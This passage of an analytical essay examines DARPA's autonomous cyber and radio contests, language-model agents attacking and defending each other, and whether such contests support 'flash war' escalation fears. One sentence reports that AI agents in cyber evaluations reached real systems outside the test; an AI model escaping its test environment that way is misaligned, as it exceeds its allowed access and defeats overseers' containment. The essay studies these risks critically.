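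The learned controller had trouble keeping up because each table described how a particular rival had behaved when the team collected its data. Zylinium, for instance, added its two aggressive modes near the end of the third year. After a change like that, the same reported score and bandwidth could be followed by a very different response, and the old entries would be wrong. To correct them, the team needed matches against the new software, and Shea lists a shortage of training data among the contest's lessons. The hand-written rules referred only to scores and channels, so they still applied after a rival changed.

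Shea suggested that a learned controller would probably need more exploration, deliberately trying moves that do not look best to notice when the opponent has changed. A network that explores during a match gives up some points. He also suggested a system for switching between controllers and a simulator that uses fewer resources than Colosseum.

SCATTER used learning for a different task, predicting which slots other networks would occupy next. It used rules to set a target score from rivals' reports. Giannoulis and colleagues trained the neural network that made the predictions on recordings from the second- and third-year scrimmages, then let it keep learning during matches. At first they carried over what it learned from one match to the next. Once it performed well in most scenarios, they started each match with the same version and discarded what it learned during the match.

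A program that predicts signals can check each prediction almost at once, because the slot turns out to be busy or empty. An agent that chooses a strategy learns much more slowly, since the match score depends on every network's moves and a flow earns nothing until it has lasted for its hold time. This may be why SCATTER could keep training its predictor during matches, while GatorWings' agents learned too slowly to keep up with opponents that changed in a few weeks.

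### Five copies of one network

After Colosseum moved to Northeastern University, Shea and Wong ran an experiment there that avoided the problem of changing opponents by using the same GatorWings radio design and the same decision software for all five networks. They also removed the competition by setting the threshold at the highest possible score, so every network always received the score of the weakest.

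Each network had an agent that used deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of values with a neural network. Its input was 28 numbers that described its own network and its four neighbours. These included the distances between the networks, which the earlier agents had lacked. Each second the agent proposed how many channels to use, from 0 to 20. A fixed list of priorities, much like the one in the hand-written controller, then determined which channels to use. The network changed its schedule only every 11 seconds, so that flows could last through the 10-second hold time.

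Shea and Wong collected training data from eight runs. They then compared five runs of the trained agents with five runs in which every network received an equal share of four channels.

| Strategy | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, five runs | 10,922 | 11,594 | 11,313 |
| Deep Q-learning, five runs | 15,963 | 17,315 | 16,751 |

The learned strategy scored 48 percent more on average, and its worst run beat the best run with equal shares by more than 4,000 points. Five runs are enough to establish this difference, because the networks, positions and traffic were the same every time. The learned strategy's score was well short of the maximum of 26,760. A single network with the whole band to itself scored 26,058.

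In the run that Shea and Wong examine closely, each agent used five channels most of the time. Five networks with five separate channels each would need 25 megahertz, but the band had 20. The two networks that were farthest apart settled on the same five channels, and the three between them each took five channels of their own, which filled the band exactly. The networks found this arrangement through announcements, measurements and the fixed priority list, without anyone assigning the channels.

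It is harder to tell how much of the gain required learning. Shea and Wong did not test a rule that gave every network five channels, and the same priority list might have arranged those channels just as well. The five networks also had the same positions in all ten runs, so the agents may have learned the right number of channels for that one layout.

The arrangement broke down for short periods, when networks changed channels and disrupted each other's flows. Every interrupted flow then had to complete its hold time again, which lowered the scores. Shea and Wong attribute these disruptions to the five networks making their decisions separately and at different times, not to the learning algorithm.

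Their explanation is plausible, since a network that moves to a channel its neighbour has not yet left will collide with it, even if both moves were sensible. But the agents may also have contributed to the disruption by varying their demands between four and six channels, since each change could force a network to rearrange its channels. A network with a fixed share had less reason to move. Rerunning the experiment with synchronised decisions would show how much of the disruption came from timing, but Shea and Wong do not report such a run.

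## The AI Cyber Challenge and contests between language-model agents

DARPA returned to cyber reasoning systems in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran until 2025 with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. The systems all searched the same software, but unlike in the Cyber Grand Challenge, they could not attack each other. The 2025 finalists had to find and repair flaws in real open-source projects instead of small services written for the contest. The projects included curl, a common tool for transferring files, and Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code.

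The teams also had language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can read and write code. Every finalist combined them with fuzzers, the tools the 2016 machines had relied on.

The fullest account is *SoK* by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had the code of all seven finalists and the organisers' database of results. They were not neutral, because the lead authors belong to Team Atlanta, which won, and others come from two of the losing teams and from Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest.

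### Points for saving a developer's time

Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 reduced them to seven. The final ran for about 143 hours in 2025, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 projects and contained 63 planted flaws. The organisers wrote most of the flaws, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model could not reproduce the answers from its training text.

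In 16 of the challenges, a system had to search a whole project for flaws. In the other 32, it received a set of changes to a project and had to check whether they introduced a flaw. Some challenges came with an automatic checker's bug report, which could be false.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability: an input that makes the program misbehave, for example by crashing | 1 to 2 |
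| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether a bug report is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle that links the submissions about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

According to Zhang and colleagues, the points reflect how much of a developer's time a submission would save, or waste if it was wrong. The first three kinds of submission lost value over time, falling to half for a last-minute submission.

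A system also lost part of its points on a challenge if too many of its submissions were wrong. It lost 6 percent if half were right and 13 percent if 40 percent were right. Both figures fit a formula in which a system keeps 1 − (1 − r)⁴ of its points, where r is the share of its submissions that were correct. A system could therefore submit some guesses, since one that was right 90 percent of the time lost almost nothing.

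A proof was easier to produce than in the 2016 final, because a crash was now enough.

The teams affected each other in one way. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs that all seven teams had submitted, so a rival's proof could expose a patch that fixed only part of a flaw. The same was true in the 2015 qualifier. Teams earned nothing for breaking a rival's patch.

### What separated the finalists

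The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The scores come from Zhang and colleagues. The last column lists the deductions for inaccuracy, which are already included in the first four columns.

| Team (system) | Proofs | Patches | Verdicts | Bundles | Final score | Lost to inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (Atlantis) | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 0.4 |
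| Trail of Bits (Buttercup) | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 0.6 |
| Theori (RoboDuck) | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 16.3 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain) | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 13.5 |
| Shellphish (Artiphishell) | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (BugBuster) | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

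Theori lost second place, and $1.5 million, through wrong submissions. Without the deductions it would have led Trail of Bits by about seven points.

Most of the other gaps came from system failures. Trail of Bits and Theori kept up early on, then almost stopped scoring partway through. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches. Even the winner failed silently on every challenge from one Java project.

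After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran some standard tools on the challenges to find out how hard they were. A fuzzer without any language model found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, correctly patched 33 when given a working proof for each flaw. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that merely applied such tools reliably would have finished in the top three. This conclusion makes the winner's engineering look good, but it is consistent with the failures the other teams reported.

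Language models helped six of the seven systems each prove between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Most of these flaws were in challenges that gave the system a recent code change, where a model could read the new code and work out what input would trigger the mistake.

### Checking the reported results

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA had first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, which ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* also uses. DARPA also writes that the teams patched 68 percent "of the vulnerabilities identified", but 43 is 68 percent of the 63 planted flaws and 80 percent of the 54 found.

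These totals combine the results of seven systems. A proof earned at most 2 points, so Team Atlanta alone must have proved at least 40 flaws, planted or real, to score its 79.6 points.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11, while Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. Later checking may explain the difference, since DARPA published its count in the week of the results, when the organisers had only begun reporting the flaws to the projects' maintainers. The maintainers had found and patched at least one of the 18 in parallel.

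DARPA presented the final as a large advance on the semifinal. In 2024, it reported that the semifinal systems had found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, figures it later gave as 37 and 25 percent of the total. Some of the rise must be real progress, but the finalists also had larger budgets, new challenges and three unscored practice rounds. The organisers had also dropped a semifinal rule that a team's patch counted only if the team had itself proved the flaw, which had held back teams good at patching.

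The widely repeated cost of $152 per task is harder to interpret. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this is the average cost of one successful submission of any kind, and the teams spent $359,000 in all, which implies about 2,360 successes. Even if all seven systems had proved and patched every planted flaw and judged all 13 bug reports correctly, those successes and the 91 correct bundles they made would total only 1,064. The average therefore probably includes repeated submissions. Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

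DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A bounty pays for one distinct flaw, and the teams spent about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws that DARPA counted. Seven teams were looking for the same flaws, so one good system working alone might spend less per flaw. Neither figure includes the cost of the two years of engineering.

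### Why the systems did not attack each other

DARPA's announcement of the results does not explain why it left out the attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible, came closest to explaining it when she told reporters that the contest had changed what people thought possible in finding "but really more importantly fixing" flaws, as Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* reports. Her emphasis on fixing explains why a patch earned three times as much as a proof, but not why nobody tried to break the patches. Zhang and colleagues say only that the contest had to limit its scope, and they suggest having systems attack competitors' patches in future editions.

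Two practical reasons seem likely, though neither comes from the organisers. A contest that paid for working exploits against curl or Wireshark would have produced attacks on software in everyday use, unlike the 2016 contest on DECREE, and the systems found real flaws in these projects as well as planted ones. Many of the projects were also libraries that other programs call for tasks such as reading images. A library does not run as a service that a rival could attack or that referees could test for availability.

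Without attacks between teams, the contest produced less evidence about whether the patches worked. Zhang and colleagues had experts review patches by Claude Code and a simpler agent, all of which had passed every automatic check, including a test against the original proof of the flaw. The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches and 26 of the simpler agent's 57. Some of the rejected patches blocked only the route used in the proof, so the flaw could still be reached by another. A rival trying to break the patch could study the patched program and would look for the other route. In the 2025 final, such a patch failed only if a team had already submitted a proof that used the other route or if the organisers' own checks caught it.

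An opponent would not have caught every bad patch. One patch in the same experiment stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Catching that kind of error requires good functional tests.

The contest also gives no evidence about the decisions that mattered most in 2016. Patching required no downtime, so no system had to judge whether a rival was about to attack, and holding back a proof only reduced its value. The teams' best policy was to submit each proof as soon as they had it, and all seven did.

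### Language-model agents as opponents

The published matches in which language models attack each other are small. The contestants are agents, meaning language models that can run commands, read the results and choose the next step.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 matches of 15 minutes each, played on a commercial hacking-practice site with the model Claude Sonnet 4 on both sides. Each team received an identical vulnerable computer and had two agents, one to attack the opponent's computer and one to defend its own. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its services running.

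Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. In nine of those, neither team captured a flag or lost any points for availability. Balassone and colleagues attribute three of the 11 wins to captured flags, but in two of those, both teams had captured the same number and the winner's services had stayed up longer. So availability decided ten of the 11 wins. In six of these ten, neither attacker ever got into the other team's computer, and the teams probably caused their own lost points. The defending agents often broke a service by changing settings that had nothing to do with a flaw.

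The paper mainly compares attack with defence. Of the 46 teams (two per match), 25 patched at least one flaw and 13 got into the opponent's computer, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But the tasks were unequal, because the defender had full control of its computer while the attacker started with only a network address. When Balassone and colleagues counted only teams that patched a flaw and kept every service fully available, the defenders' total fell to 11, which they read as rough parity. With so few matches, though, the data are compatible with a lead of about 22 percentage points for attackers or 14 for defenders.

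The 2025 paper *Cybersecurity AI* comes from the developers of the agent software it tests. During matches, people stepped in with advice when an agent got stuck opening a connection to its target, though the agents did not always follow it. This human help made the matches less autonomous than the 2016 final, where Mayhem's builders could only watch when it stalled.

A second set of matches, from *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), uses the same agent software and ten vulnerable computers that the developers built. The developers entered their own model, alias1, against models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 20-minute matches. The table counts each computer as one result.

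| Source | Opponents | Results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balassone and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 on both sides | 23 | 12 draws, 11 wins |
| *CAIBench* | alias1 against GPT-5 | 10 | alias1 won 2, drew 4 and lost 4 |
| *CAIBench* | alias1 against Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | alias1 won 3, drew 5 and lost 2 |

The developers then matched alias1, running in their own software, against four commercial and open-source coding agents on two of the easiest computers. They report that alias1 scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent. This figure exaggerates the lead because it compares alias1's best results from four matchups with each opponent's result from one. Across the four matchups, alias1 took an average of about 70 percent of the points.

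Neither paper shows that the agents reacted to each other. In 14 of the 23 matches between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, neither agent broke into the other's computer, so the defenders had no intrusion to respond to. When an attack failed, Balassone and colleagues sometimes could not tell whether the defender had stopped it, the attacker had made a mistake or the agent had done nothing. In the match they describe in most detail, the defending agent searched its own computer and repaired what it found, which it could have done without an opponent.

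*CAIBench* reports that services broke often and attackers rarely succeeded. Matches of 15 or 20 minutes left much less time than the 2016 final for studying a rival's patch and attacking again, even with more capable agents.

Other work has an agent plan against an opponent but does not show how two such planners behave together. A later paper with a similar title, *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), adds a planner based on game theory. A language model reads the logs of an attack and maps the possible routes through the target, which takes human experts hours or days. The planner uses this map to guide the attacking or defending agent. This brings language-model agents closer to the approach that Bao and colleagues tried on the 2016 data.

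*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) tests language models as defenders of a simulated network, alone and alongside agents trained by reinforcement learning. The attackers follow a fixed script with a limited set of states, which makes results easier to compare but prevents the attackers from finding new ways around a defence.

The models in these matches date from 2025, and Zhang and colleagues point to a jump in language models' hacking ability early in 2026. Newer models would probably break in more often, giving the defenders something to react to but also making the matches riskier to hold. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents had reached real systems outside the test during cyber evaluations, and Anthropic disclosed the same of its own agents. The 2016 final had two separate safeguards, the air gap and DECREE,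 so if either had failed, the other would have remained in place.

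## What the cases share, and how far they speak for real conflict

DARPA's three contests and the matches between language-model agents gave the competitors very different chances to react to each other.

| | Cyber Grand Challenge final, 2016 | Spectrum Collaboration Challenge championship, 2019 | AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | Matches between language-model agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
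| Incentive | Cash by rank; a successful attack cost the victim points | Cash by rank; no network collected its own score until the weakest reached the threshold | Cash by rank; no points for breaking a rival's patch | Points for captured flags and working services |
| What a competitor could observe | Rivals' patched programs, traffic to its own server, total scores | Rivals' signals and their reported positions, frequencies and scores | Nothing it could use against a rival | The rival's computer, over the network |
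| Fastest reaction to a rival | About 5 minutes for an attack, 10 for a patch | About 1 second | None needed | Some minutes, in matches of 15 or 20 |
| Room to adapt during play | Machines chose among prepared tactics | Mostly fixed rules and thresholds | Systems worked alone | Agents planned each step, sometimes with human advice |
| Penalty for harm | Lost points for breaking one's own service, none for slowing a rival's | A shared low score if the weakest network failed; deductions for disturbing incumbents | A lower score for wrong submissions | Lost points for breaking one's own service |
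| Who caused the surprises | Authors of the services, builders of decoys, software faults | Engineers, in the last weeks of practice | Software faults, developers of the real projects | Defending agents that broke their own services |

The scoring explains much of what the machines did. A machine that did nothing would have come third in 2016, the radio teams became greedier when the final rewarded rank, and the 2025 finalists submitted every proof immediately because they lost points by waiting. Shea, whose team won the radio contest, listed as one of his lessons that the "reward structure drives spectrum sharing behaviors". His slides also list "channels to jam" among the settings the winning radio could adjust.

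Competitors also did themselves a lot of damage. Mayhem stalled, Mechanical Phish withdrew good patches, several systems in the AI Cyber Challenge stopped scoring after software failures, and language-model agents broke services they were supposed to defend. Embedded Intelligence Research wrote that before the knockout rounds it most feared that its own engineers might introduce a bug at the last moment.

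Of the four contests, though, only the radio contest gives much evidence about escalation, because its radios could take some spectrum, measure what happened, and take more a second later. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge did not interact, and the language-model attackers rarely broke in, so the defenders had little to react to. The 2016 machines did attack each other, but the rules left them no way to escalate, since a second attack on the same copy in a round took no further points from the victim and there was no more severe kind of attack.

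### The flash-war argument

The idea of a flash war predates both finals. Defense One (2015) used the term for autonomous weapons interacting in a feedback loop, and called the danger especially acute in cyberspace. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked at the Pentagon, makes the case at length in *Army of None* (2018). Like most writers on the subject, he starts from the stock market.

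On 6 May 2010 the trading firm Waddell & Reed used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs act within millionths of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. A sale that would normally have taken hours took 20 minutes.

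The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 10 percent. Then an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices recovered. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts the temporary loss at almost $1 trillion.

A simplified version of the loop shows when it gets out of control. Let V be the volume traded in one minute, B the trading that has nothing to do with the sale, and k the number of times that traders resell each contract within the minute. Each contract the algorithm sells then produces 1 + k trades, so

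next V = B + 0.09 × (1 + k) × V

If k is 5, the number multiplying V is 0.54, and the volume settles at a little over twice its normal level. If k is more than about 10, that number exceeds 1, and the volume keeps growing until something stops it.

Scharre's other example is a price war between two booksellers on Amazon. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first. Together, these rules raised the price by about 27 percent a day until a biology book cost $23.7 million. If the price had started near $135, where it ended up afterwards, the climb would have taken about seven weeks. The programs acted slowly, and the price got so high because nobody was checking.

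Zylinium's main rule in the radio contest worked the other way, because flooding the band tended to make the network back off, but its rule for last place had no such safeguard.

Programs in both the contests and the crash also made the mistake of acting on signals that could be misleading. Waddell & Reed's algorithm sold more when volume rose, which made sense only if volume reflected real demand. Mechanical Phish withdrew its patches when services slowed down, which made sense only if the patches had caused the slowdown. GatorWings' hand-written controller added channels when rivals reported high scores, which made sense only if the reports were true. All of these mistakes could happen without a hostile opponent.

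Scharre thinks the same algorithm might have done no harm on another day. Investors were already nervous about European debt, and a London trader later admitted that he had been placing fake orders that day to move prices.

Bradford Tousley, then the director of a DARPA technology office, told Scharre in an interview that the analogy between markets and war was great. But he didn't worry about a flash war, because weapons take time to travel. Even a hypersonic missile might need 20 minutes to cover 700 miles. He made exceptions for cyberspace and electronic warfare (fighting with and over radio signals), where things can go wrong in milliseconds.

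Scharre largely agrees. He finds a physical flash war unlikely but a flash cyberwar "a real possibility". It would happen through automated hacking back, in which a defender's software responds to an attack with a counterattack and the other side's software does the same. He writes that no case of this is publicly known.

Tousley's exceptions are the subjects of DARPA's two contests. But neither contest tested anything at the speed he had in mind, since even the radios took about a second to react.

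### What strategy writers take from the contests

Scharre describes the Cyber Grand Challenge in the chapter after the one on the crash, but he uses it as proof that autonomous hacking is possible, not as evidence about escalation. He quotes Walker, the program manager, who said the systems could "create their own knowledge" and that this was a line nobody had crossed before.

Much of the account in *Army of None* comes from David Brumley, whose company built Mayhem. The chapter describes Mayhem as reasoning about which patch to use and when, but it doesn't mention Mayhem's stall or its sixth place in both attack and defence. Scharre also writes that taking over a rival's program earned more points than stealing data from it, but the published formula gave both the same number of points.

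Brumley told Scharre that his team had built a patch that worked normally but contained an attack on the tools a rival would use to analyse it. They never used it in the contest. Brumley calls this "counter-autonomy" and compares it to poker, where "you play the opponent". The honeypot another team fielded is better evidence about machines as opponents, because Thompson could check in the records that rivals fell for it.

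*Cyber Autonomy* (2020), by Ko, a security researcher at the University of Queensland, also treats the final as proof that the technology is feasible. But Ko notes that the game left out real constraints on patching. For example, software that runs a nuclear power plant can't be switched off abruptly for a patch. In 2018 organisations took 39 days on average to patch a vulnerable system, whereas a machine in the final could install a patch in two rounds, with a known amount of downtime. Ko also distinguishes self-repair from hacking back, which many discussions of autonomous cyber defence treat as the same thing.

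Some sources cite the contests much more loosely. Modern War Institute's *Teaching Technology Innovation and Modern War at Stanford Part 5* wrongly describes the Cyber Grand Challenge as seed funding for systems that search big data for signs of weapons proliferation.

More recent writers on these risks usually use the stock market as their example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares autonomous weapons that meet in combat to trading algorithms, and Scharre was still using the example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The 13 case studies in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a long report on what can go wrong when AI systems interact, include the crash but neither of DARPA's contests.

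That is unfortunate for the radio contest, which had separately built systems, partly shared interests and reactions within a second. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises those who deploy AI agents to test for behaviour that emerges when the agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own safety evaluation. The matches in Colosseum did this hundreds of times with competing networks.

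The newer literature often offers opinion instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, quotes one who expects people to lose control of millions of interacting agents and another who sees such interactions mainly as a catalyst for other risks. These worries are reasonable, but they are not observations of systems interacting.

### From a contest to a conflict

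A strong argument from the contests to war would start with how the radio networks behaved. Separate teams built networks that reacted to each other within about a second, and made them more aggressive because the rules rewarded it and their rivals were doing the same. Nobody could intervene during a match, and some networks took spectrum they didn't need while weaker ones struggled. Militaries have similar reasons to build fast, aggressive systems for cyberspace and electronic warfare, where distance gives people no extra time to react. On this argument, those systems could escalate a conflict before anyone had decided to.

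In the 2016 final the referees launched every attack themselves, so they always knew who was responsible. Real attacks can be harder to trace. In 2007, by Scharre's account, attackers used more than a million hijacked computers to overwhelm Estonian websites and banks. Russia denied involvement, and it took two years for a Russian official to confirm that a government-backed group had done it. A system that hit back automatically might have hit the owners of the hijacked computers. The contests leave out this danger, so on this point they make conflict look safer than it is.

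The referees could also stop play, as they did when Mayhem stalled. Stock exchanges have similar powers. Since 2012, trading in a share stops for five minutes if its price stays outside a set range for more than 15 seconds. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law sees this as a model for military AI. But "there's no 'time out' in the military", as Tousley put it, because no one has authority over two opposing armies in the way an exchange has over its traders.

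Every team also knew the scoring formula, which restrained the radios. Shea lists "incentivizing and enforcing" among the problems that remain for real spectrum sharing. States have no common formula, and the same act can have very different consequences for them. Scharre notes that several countries have shot down foreign drones without starting a larger conflict, perhaps because nobody disputed whose airspace it was. But when Japan said it would shoot down drones over the Senkaku Islands, which both it and China claim, China replied that it would treat this as an act of war.

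States share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, which makes the radio contest a better comparison than the cyber final. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that such agents will intensify competition between states by making attacks cheaper, but it also considers the states' desire to avoid undue escalation. That desire might not carry over into the software, since Zylinium's network held back only where its engineers had programmed it to.

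The stakes are also higher in real conflict. A team that lost a contest lost some money. When an automated system makes a mistake in the market, exchanges can cancel the trades, as they did with tens of thousands in 2010. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out that the market recovered but that nothing could undo the destruction from a single nuclear weapon. Higher stakes make an accident worse, but they also give governments a reason not to hand the decision to a machine.

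The contests can't show which effect would be stronger, because DARPA required every competitor to be autonomous. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the answer depends on how vulnerable a state feels. A nuclear power that is confident it could still retaliate after a first strike has less need to adopt AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed more likely. The article makes this argument tentatively, and neither contest involved a similar choice.

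American officials didn't agree on how much to delegate to machines either. Tousley saw a role for autonomy only in defensive cyber operations. Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was willing to let a machine launch a cyber counterattack, though he admitted that a counterattack might bring down an airliner by mistake. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons exempted cyberweapons. Scharre, who helped write it, says including them would have made it very hard to get any policy at all.

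The contests were also sealed off, so the machines couldn't harm bystanders, except for the incumbents in the radio matches. A proof of vulnerability in the 2016 final could hit only the copy it was aimed at. By contrast, Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, infected more than 100,000 computers even though its designers had limited each copy to three further infections by USB drive. The 2010 crash likewise spread from one kind of contract to the wider stock market.

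There are also too few runs to say much about rare events. If a serious runaway happened in one match out of a thousand, there would be a 98 percent chance of seeing none in the 23 matches between copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The chance would still be about 42 percent for the roughly 875 matches in the radio contest's two preliminary events, even if somebody checked every one. Markets provide far more data, which is a good reason to keep using the market analogy despite its faults. Scharre writes that a handful of trading halts happen on an average day, and that one day in August 2015 had more than 1,200.

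Finally, most of the accounts come from people who took part. Embedded Intelligence Research blamed its third place partly on how aggressive other teams were, which may be true but also takes some of the blame off the team. DARPA and Shea give different accounts of how GatorWings won. Outsiders can check many such claims about the cyber final against the public archive. But the best evidence of machines escalating against each other comes from the radio contest, and it relies heavily on one team's description of one practice match.

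So the argument from these contests to real war is weak as it stands. The contests show that separately built machines can affect each other quickly, and that engineers will write aggressive rules when aggression is rewarded. They don't show a feedback loop that kept growing, and they give almost no evidence about whether governments would build one and leave it running.

### Rivals who have never practised together

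Someone worried about flash wars could reply that the contests were too gentle to represent real conflict. The radio teams had practised against each other for years and agreed on a message format. Enemies do neither, so their machines should misread each other more often.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* provides some evidence for this. It describes an experiment with two language models, one adapted to American driving rules, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other to Indian rules, under which they move left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. But the two models had the same goal, and the researchers had chosen rules that clash. The result shows that unfamiliar systems can get in each other's way, but it does not show that they escalate.

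The same report explains when practice should matter. In a two-player zero-sum game, some strategy guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a designer can in principle ignore the opponent. When the players' interests partly coincide, there can be many good ways to behave that don't work together, such as driving on the left and driving on the right. The reply is therefore strongest for situations like the radio contest. A new network that entered the band without the common message format would have collided with the others much more, and could not have detected which of them were performing poorly.

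The cyber final comes close to testing how machines respond to an opponent, since the seven systems had never competed against each other before. They sometimes handled each other badly, and several chased the honeypot, but nothing ran out of control. That is only mildly reassuring, because the rules left no way to escalate.

Practice also made things worse, because it led Zylinium to add its flooding modes. If the teams had first met in Los Angeles, at least one of them would have behaved less aggressively. Although strangers misjudge each other, rivals who know each other well have more reason to prepare hostile tactics.

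I think the reply is about half right. Real opponents would probably collide and misinterpret more than the contest machines did, but that doesn't mean they would be more aggressive.

Military rivals do learn about each other by watching each other's systems for years and redesigning their own in response. The closest real parallel to the last weeks of the radio contest may be Conficker, a worm that began spreading in 2008 and at one point infected an estimated 8 to 15 million computers. Scharre describes how its creators answered each countermeasure with a new version, often within weeks, releasing as many as five. People made all the moves on both sides, and they had plenty of time to think.
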